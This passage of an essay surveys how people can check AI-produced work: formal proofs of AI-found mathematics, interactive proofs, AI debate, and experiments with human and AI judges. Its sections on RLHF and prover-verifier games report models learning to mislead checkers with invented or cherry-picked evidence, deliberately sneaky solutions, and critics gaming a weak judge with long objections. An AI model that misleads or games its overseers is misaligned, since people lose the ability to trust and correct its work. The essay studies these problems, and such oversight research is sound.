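| Readable edition | 300,000 lines | The same | Brevity, and ordinary mathematical prose |
| Compact edition | 76,000 lines | The same | Material that would make it easier to read |
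| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | The Riemann hypothesis, if all thirteen assumptions hold | Certainty, and the wider result |

A mathematician can combine the certainty of the code with the readability of the guide only if both contain the same argument, and the kernel can't check the guide. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof that came with the announcement doesn't correspond to the written one. In such a case, the theorem can be secure while the explanation that people read remains unchecked.

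Relying on readers instead also has problems. On the day Alpöge released the code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same general result by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. According to Torres, readers using AI models took about eight hours to report problems in it to Vakil.

### Two results that people can check themselves

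Researchers made faster progress with an October result about 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition in a list, with conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A proposed choice is easy to check, but finding one by trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ attempts for n variables.

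The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. There is supposed to be a fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm needs time 2^(cn). OpenAI's AI refuted this with an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of

n × log log n / √(log n),

times a constant in the exponent. The fraction multiplying n eventually falls below any fixed c. It falls extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is still n for 65,536 variables and drops to half of n only at about 10⁷⁷ variables. This is a result about what is possible in principle, and the simpler proofs were able to take advantage of that.

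Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), on a website that labels papers by how well people understand them. The paper's label is "Human understanding: some parts". According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each published a proof within days, concentrating on simplicity rather than the best possible running time. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the result. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. They say the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was invaluable in exploring approaches and turning sketches into proofs (quoted in Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

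O'Donnell and Kintali accepted a slower algorithm than the fastest known one, which appears in a more complicated paper. Theirs still disproves the hypothesis, because any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than every multiple of n is enough.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fitted into a single social media post, so it never needed shrinking. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, which turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² from the second number undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the original.

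In July 2026 Alpöge announced a map that disproves this, found by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. It sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

- y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³
- 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y
- 2x − x³z − 3x²y

The mathematician John Baez (2026) explained how to check it. The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer can confirm by multiplying everything out. But three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo this, because it would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points.

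A reader can check the three points with school arithmetic. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so xy + 1 and 3xy + 4 are both −1/2. The first of the three numbers is then 9/4 × 1/4 − 13/2 × 1/8, or 9/16 − 13/16, which is −1/4 as claimed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the map on the day of the announcement, using Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker unrelated to Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

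Anyone can verify this result, but the arithmetic doesn't show how someone could have thought of the map. The mathematician Terence Tao took up that problem the next day in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). Weinreich (2026) objects in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that Tao's digestion reports thoughts that an AI generated, and compares people in this position to messengers. The comparison seems too harsh, because a reader who follows an explanation understands the result whoever wrote the explanation. But Weinreich is right that mathematicians learn a great deal by working out and writing up an argument themselves, and they lose that if an AI does both.

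It isn't clear yet whether the Riemann proof will shrink in the same way. A refutation needs only one algorithm or one map, while the Riemann proof has to show that no zero is misplaced. It also draws on a very wide range of modern number theory. But it was released only two weeks ago, and Alpöge expects much shorter arguments.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

The argument over unreadable proofs began long before AI could write them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used a computer to check them, which nobody could do by hand.

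The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the four-colour theorem changed the concept of proof. He held that traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole argument and see that it is correct. Someone who accepts the four-colour theorem depends instead on evidence that the computer worked properly, as a physicist depends on an instrument. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He argued that an appeal to a computer has the same form, though we have better grounds for trusting computers.

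Formal proofs have made those grounds much stronger. Appel and Haken relied on programs written for one problem, but mathematicians have since formalized the four-color theorem, so a general-purpose checker can verify every step. Tymoczko's main point still holds, because nobody can survey 17 million lines, and people who accept the Riemann hypothesis because of them are relying on evidence about software and hardware.

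De Toffoli and Duede similarly argue that a proof is special because it lets a mathematician believe a theorem for reasons that don't depend on anyone's testimony. She can, in principle, check all of it herself. They concede that ordinary proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, and that the standard explanation of why such proofs work is that someone could formalize them.

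That concession makes it hard to deny that formal proofs justify belief. If a readable proof establishes a theorem because a formal proof underlies it, the formal proof should establish the theorem too. Anyone who wants to know only whether the Riemann hypothesis is true now has better evidence than exists for most published theorems, and the Lean and Mathlib communities were right to certify it with "full confidence". They certified nothing more, and said they looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. The remaining disagreement is largely about what mathematicians should call a proof and what they should value.

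Tao's essay separates these aims further, into five stages that a result can pass through: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and it becomes part of the standard theory. AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the rest. Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them, which he calls "proof indigestion". In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three AI-assisted results from most to least digested, starting with a proof about fluid flow that people could read and ending with the Riemann proof.

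Better writing by AI may not solve this. Tao warns that an explanation can be too polished, making routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or a lemma proved with unusual care, so readers know where to slow down.

AI systems also seem to build proofs differently from people. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. About 40 percent of the models' citations were to definitions and other basic principles, compared with 13 percent in a standard English edition of Euclid. People more often cited theorems they had already proved. The models' proofs were also longer, averaging between 375 and 702 words, compared with 314 for the human proofs. Li and colleagues didn't test whether readers found the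 models' proofs harder. But a proof that keeps returning to basic principles hides the intermediate results that people use to organise a subject, which fits mathematicians' complaints.

Formal checking has sometimes helped people understand a proof. The German mathematician Peter Scholze finished a proof so complicated that he wasn't certain it was right, and in 2020 he asked Buzzard whether it could be written in Lean (Quanta Magazine, 2021). According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant for finding a way "through the thick jungle that this proof is". But the team had to work through the argument piece by piece, and an AI now does that work for them. Dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Buzzard, who has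 led a human project to formalize the theorem since 2024, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (2026).

### Software and other exact questions

Programs can have specifications too, but a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify. For example, a programmer who wants to prove that a compression program never damages a file could specify that compressing any file and then decompressing it gives back the original. This is short and exact, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies it. The programmer has to add that the files get smaller, and then has to decide which files, since no lossless method can shorten all of them.

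Until recently, the main obstacle was the labor of writing the proofs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. Langley cites their finding that the proof took about ten times as long as designing and writing the program, and needed more than 20 lines for every line of code. Language models can now write much of this kind of proof. People don't need to read the proof if they have read the specification and the proof checker's kernel accepts the proof.

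Many ordinary programs have no specification. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out that Python has no precise written definition and is, in practice, whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. They had AI agents copy parts of CPython into Lean, test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about the copy. The agents wrote 613,318 lines and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash the program or corrupt its memory. By November 2026 the project had covered about 16 percent of CPython.

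The kernel guarantees the theorems about the copies, but only the tests support the claim that each copy behaves like the real program. Anyone who applies the theorems to the real program is therefore also relying on a sample of test cases. Every proof about something outside mathematics depends on a similar claim that the formal version matches the real thing, and outside software the evidence for that claim is usually much weaker.

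A kernel could check that a patient's records meet a formal definition of pneumonia, but the records may be wrong or incomplete, so this wouldn't prove that the patient has pneumonia. Similarly, the bank could prove that its program calculates every applicant's debt ratio correctly, but not that a particular woman will repay, because that doesn't follow from anything the bank knows about her. Political analyses are even harder to specify formally, because two people who disagree about whether a policy is fair would probably also disagree about any formal definition of fairness.

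Economists could write a forecast's assumptions and conclusions in Lean and have the kernel check that the conclusions follow. This would expose gaps in the reasoning, but the conclusions would be only as reliable as the assumptions. It could even make matters worse, because if two assumptions contradict each other, as the ones about interest rates did in the earlier forecast, the kernel would accept a proof of any conclusion, just as the text-cutting bug allowed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone would have to think to check whether the assumptions can all be true together, and then judge whether they are true, which a proof checker can't help with.

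## Stronger systems that answer to a weaker checker

Few arguments about loans, patients or interest rates will ever be written as formal proofs. But a person can also test a claim by questioning whoever makes it, and a few well-chosen questions can be enough even if the questioner knows far less.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts the balls behind her back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. He is always right if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and he is right half the time. A false claim has about a one in a million chance (1/2²⁰) of surviving 20 rounds. If he answers all 20 correctly, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, though she still can't see the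 difference and doesn't know which ball is red.

This is an interactive proof, a method computer scientists developed in the 1980s, in which a weaker verifier questions a strong but untrusted prover. The method has to be complete, meaning an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and sound, meaning no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. The test with the balls is sound only if the friend can't see her swap them.

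### Checking a million terms in 20 rounds

Adi Shamir's theorem from the early 1990s, written IP = PSPACE, shows that every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, has an interactive proof with a fast verifier. The perfect chess program described earlier needs little memory, because it only has to keep track of the line of play it is examining. A prover that could run it could therefore convince someone with an ordinary computer that White can, or can't, force a win. The verifier's work would depend on how long a game can last, not on the number of possible positions.

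The central trick replaces a claim about a huge sum with a claim about a single value. Suppose a polynomial g has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the sum of g's values over all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations.

1. The verifier asks for a short polynomial p(x), which is supposed to give the sum over the other 19 inputs when the first input is x. She checks that p(0) + p(1) equals the claimed total.
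2. She picks a random number, say 5,093, and calculates p(5,093). The prover now has to defend this value as the sum over the other 19 inputs when the first input is 5,093.
3. They repeat this for each remaining input. At the end there is nothing left to add up, and she calculates one value of g herself.

If the claimed total is false but passes the check in step 1, p must be false too. Two different cubic polynomials agree at no more than three points, so a false p almost certainly gives a false value at a random point, leaving the prover with another false claim to prove. If the verifier picks each point from a billion numbers (and does the arithmetic as remainders after division by a prime of about that size), the probability that a false total passes all 20 rounds is at most 60 in a billion.

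Probabilistically checkable proofs don't need the conversation. The prover writes out the whole proof in a longer format, and the verifier reads a handful of bits at random places. The PCP theorem shows that any formal proof can be rewritten so that these few bits expose a false claim at least half the time, however long the proof is. This works because the format spreads the effects of any error across the whole text. In an ordinary proof, an error can be confined to one line. Someone who checked 100 random lines of the 17-million-line Riemann proof would have had about one chance in 170,000 of hitting a single bad line.

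A verifier can also question two provers separately, as police do with suspects, and compare their answers. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that this lets a fast verifier check even exponentially long computations, and that blockchain companies such as Ethereum use systems that grew out of this research.

### Where the guarantees stop

The sum trick works because a polynomial has a value at 5,093, even if only 0 and 1 mean anything. Human judgement has no such extra values. A loan officer can assess an applicant who has a job (1) or doesn't (0), but not one whose employment status is 5,093. Complexity theorists would treat her as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the proof of IP = PSPACE fails for computations that consult an oracle, and they cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and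 Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover can work for all such computations. If the conclusion changes whenever any one of the oracle's answers changes, the verifier has to check every answer.

Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the conclusion can tolerate some wrong judgements. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 human judgements and would stay the same if up to 1 percent of them were wrong. To get a false conclusion accepted, the prover would have to misreport more than 100 of the judgements, and a verifier who rechecked 500 at random would miss all of those less than 1 percent of the time. The protocols also have to establish that the prover asked for the right judgements, and most of the mathematics is devoted to this. But one of their motivating examples is a long legal contract, which a single bad clause can ruin, so the method would not cover it unless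 someone found a way to build in redundancy.

The theory also assumes that the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. A human or AI verifier sometimes misses a bad step, and repetition helps only if the misses are independent. The colour-blind woman's coin tosses are independent, but someone who doesn't know enough chemistry to notice an error in round 1 will probably miss it in round 20 as well. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one language model question another about its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verifier lacked the necessary knowledge, and the answers it accepted were hardly more likely to be right than those it rejected.

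Where an exact check exists, a model can learn to prove its own answers. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove each answer to a verifier. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6 is a short proof. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

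Such a model succeeds on most inputs but not all. The verifier's guarantee covers every input, though, so no model can get it to accept a wrong answer, except with small probability. If Bob's model could prove 85 of its 100 answers, he would know which 85 he could rely on. This is much more useful to him than a score of 90 percent, but someone must already have worked out a verification procedure for the task.

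### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions that rest on human judgement. Two strong AI systems defend opposing answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a person decides who wins.

Suppose two systems run the same million-step calculation and report different results. The judge asks both for their intermediate result at step 500,000. If they agree, the dispute is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. She then repeats the question at the middle of that half, and so on. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 halvings leave a single step where the two systems agree on the input and disagree on the output. She works out that step herself. She doesn't need to check the other 999,999 steps, because if one system is honest, the other must be wrong at the step where they disagree.

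Ordinary arguments can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The dispute moves to one line, then to a library that the line uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the program.

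Debate can in principle handle as many problems as the interactive proofs described by IP = PSPACE, and unlike those proofs, it still works when the steps depend on human judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge may need to read only a few bits of the transcript, even for complex problems. But the theory requires one of the debaters to be honest and about as capable as its opponent. Training is supposed to produce honesty because lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie. Chen and colleagues regard this as the most worrying assumption.

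### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments. In her example, a 600-digit number is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors.

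A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because no number of up to 300 digits divides it. It splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. The honest debater has to choose the half that does, and the splitting repeats until one number is left, which takes about 1,000 correct choices in a row. Guessing would succeed with probability about 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. If the honest debater chooses wrongly even once, the debate ends at a number that isn't a divisor, and the judge sides with the dishonest debater.

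Here the honest debater could show the judge the test instead. Most subjects have no such test, so the debater could offer only a well-founded suspicion. The judge can't simply trust such a suspicion, because a dishonest debater could voice the same one about a correct argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore change the second debater's job. The prover still splits the claim into parts, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then pick a part and state whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two debaters repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge one directly.

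Suppose an argument has ten parts, all of which must be true, and the prover and the estimator both know that one is false but not which. The estimator gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true and the whole argument zero chance. If the prover objects that 90 percent is too low for some part, it will gain 0.1 the nine times in ten that it is right and lose 0.9 the one time it is wrong. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

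The method has conditions that exclude many good arguments. The prover must be able to answer every part it puts forward. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a majority still does even if almost a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. An argument with 100 steps that all have to hold is much less stable, because a 1 percent doubt about each step could, in the worst case, add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The method is therefore of little use for long chains of deduction.

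The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the amount rises steeply with the number of parts, q. The researchers prove a limit proportional to q × 2³ᑫ, which is 128 for two parts and about 10 billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and corrected the error. The protocol rejects any argument that doesn't meet the conditions, even if it is true, which is safer than accepting a false one but leaves the person without an answer.

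### How well judges do

These theorems describe ideal debaters, so experiments are needed to show how real judges perform. The newest large experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. In the baseline, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

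| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The second and fourth gains are statistically significant but smaller than they look, because random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The debate group started well below that, so some of its improvement may just be a return to chance. Confidence was informative, since people who were at least 75 percent sure after a debate were right 74 percent of the time. Discussion among the judges added nothing to what they had learned from the debate.

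Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 also did slightly worse after debates, though that change could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported better results for AI judges. After debates, language models told to imitate particular people were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for people. On claims about COVID-19, debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3.

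A judge may also respond to how well a side argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to set the reader's opinion. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one trick.

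Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so typical rhetoric probably has less effect than they measured. But training would select for similar rhetoric, since it rewards arguments that win.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger models with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges did much less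 checking of their own after hearing a critic. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

Older experiments found the clearest gains when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of those gains came from the debaters finding evidence, not from better checking. Experiments where the judge can't read the text may still be the more relevant ones for very long analyses, because someone with two hours to read 300,000 words of reasoning is in much the same position as that judge. Quotations from the right pages could help her a lot.

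### Training on human approval

The debaters in all these experiments with judges were finished models that had not been trained against the people judging them. Developers commonly train models on human approval, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly.

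Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects the people who check a model's answers. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Another wrote programs, which students had ten minutes to run and test. The researchers trained the first model on predicted ratings. For the second, they imitated a hurried checker by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

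| Training signal | Rise in approval | Checkers' errors before | Checkers' errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passages, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate. In the second row, the checkers ended up doing worse than chance. With that training signal, they accepted 41 percent of the wrong answers before the models were trained and 65 percent afterwards. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but they invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passages, and their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. An existing detector that almost perfectly caught a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs did no better than chance on these models' programs.

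The models were small and are now old, and the checkers had little time. But training a model of any size on checkers' approval removes only the errors they notice.

### Writing solutions that can be checked

Training a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with the model's earlier solutions.

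To address this, the researchers trained the model, called the prover, against a verifier with about a thousandth of its computing power. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then received a random role, either helpful or sneaky. It was rewarded in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did. The next verifier trained on the sneaky solutions, so later provers could rarely reuse the same trick.

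The sneaky solutions became subtle. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In a sneaky solution from the third round, Shawna is five times as old as Aliya, so the answer comes out as 75 even though every multiplication is correct.

The main human test used 75 people and 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, and ended up about as accurate as they had been before any training. But the prover's correctness improved only half as much as when it was trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. In a separate pilot, people became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, because its ten participants saw the rounds in order over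 a month and may have grown tired.

This differs from training on approval because the verifier learns from known correct answers and from solutions designed to fool it. The need for known answers also limits the method, since people most need help with problems nobody has the answers to. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, while one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

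Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another write the explanation. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tried this by training a "translator" to turn a finished solver's answers into a form that a weaker model can check. The solver lost no accuracy because its training had already ended. No one has yet tested whether people find the translations easier to check.

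### Debate during training

The need for known answers led researchers back to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics using only the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, which stayed fixed throughout. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. In the baseline, the judge read each solution without a critique. In the debate version, the Gemini model also learned to play a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell.

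Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, as in Wen and colleagues' study. With a critic, the judge's ability to recognise correct solutions held roughly steady, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent without a critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap.

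The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, the model learned to fool it sooner, but adding a rebuttal to the debate made up for this.

The success depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic won almost every time, even against correct solutions, by writing longer and longer objections, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which used easier problems, found that debate training improved accuracy but that critics still learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also acknowledge that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle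 flaw.

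## What people gain from simplified explanations, and what they miss

Most people who consult an AI system see only its recommendation, sometimes with an explanation. Unlike the judge in a debate, they don't hear an opponent attack the answer. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people tasks with known answers and counting how often they accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones, with and without the explanation.

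In many early experiments, people made better decisions with an AI's recommendations and explanations than on their own. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in these experiments was much better at the task than the people, so anything that persuaded them to agree with it would have raised their scores. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

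Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words LIME had identified as most important, and for the logic questions it was a sentence or two that a person had written. People who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90 percent, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

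| Who judged the beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw the highlighted words | 88% |

On all three tasks, people and AI did better together than either did alone, but the explanation did not improve their performance further. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, the explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, the explanation seemed to help people catch the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious anyway.

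The researchers also tried to improve the explanations by having a person choose the highlights and, when the AI was unsure, highlighting evidence for the other answer too. This didn't significantly improve accuracy, but on the beer reviews, 70 percent of the people who saw these explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. Users' opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them decide correctly.

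### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a single decision only if it lets the person verify the answer, which fits these results. They compared this view with 29 results from published experiments. In five of these, the explanation made the answer easy to verify, and people and AI together outperformed either alone all five times. In 21 of the 24 cases where it didn't, the combination failed to beat the better partner. In the other three, which include two of the tasks from Bansal and colleagues, the combination did beat the better partner, but people did just as well without the explanation.

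The same kind of explanation can help people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI answers "Ulm", a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. If the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer liked the film, because the rest of the review may call it terrible, as it does in Fok and Weld's example.

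Even a very inaccurate AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who picks the correct label out of 1,000 for 80 percent of pictures, and an AI that does so for only 10 percent. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and labels the rest herself. Her accuracy rises to 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 percent.

The pattern in the 29 results is striking, but it isn't an independent test of the idea, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the experiments were published. The five successes also come from tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, where a right answer is easy to recognise. No explanation could let the bank's loan officer verify an answer in this way, because nothing in an application shows for certain whether the applicant will repay.

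### Experiments with language models' explanations

Language models can now write a fluent explanation for each case, in place of highlighted words. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that natural-language explanations made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right, raising the share who did from 69.9 to 74.6 percent (odds ratio 1.26, 95 percent confidence interval 1.07 to 1.50). When the AI was wrong, people corrected it 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the effect of explanations did not clearly differ between right and wrong advice.

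An experiment like this can still show a rise in overall accuracy. If the AI were right 80 percent of the time, people would make the right decision in about 64 percent of cases without explanations and 67 percent with them. But someone who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would be right in 80 percent of cases.

Other reports describe a similar gap between how people feel about explanations and what they do with them. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, while adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users looked at the explanations and welcomed them, but accepted about as many suggestions with them as without. The researchers suspect the explanations weren't noticeable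 or concise enough.

The third, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, had about 200 people assess claims with an AI's help. They rated explanations a third to a half of a standard deviation more helpful than no explanation, a small to medium effect. They also reported using the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5 percent) than when it was wrong (48.1 percent). But one participant described spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

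*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways designers can stop people from accepting wrong answers. They can encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, or help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Fok and Weld's argument implies that evidence is better wherever it can settle the question, as an encyclopedia sentence can. Where it can't, information about reliability may be all a designer can offer.

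### When the checker errs more often than the system

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers. In ordinary use, the person judging the AI's answers does not know them, and makes mistakes too. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 98 percent of them right, and a reviewer misjudges 5 percent of the right answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer objects |
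|---|---|---|
| 980 right answers | 931 | 49 |
| 20 wrong answers | 1 | 19 |

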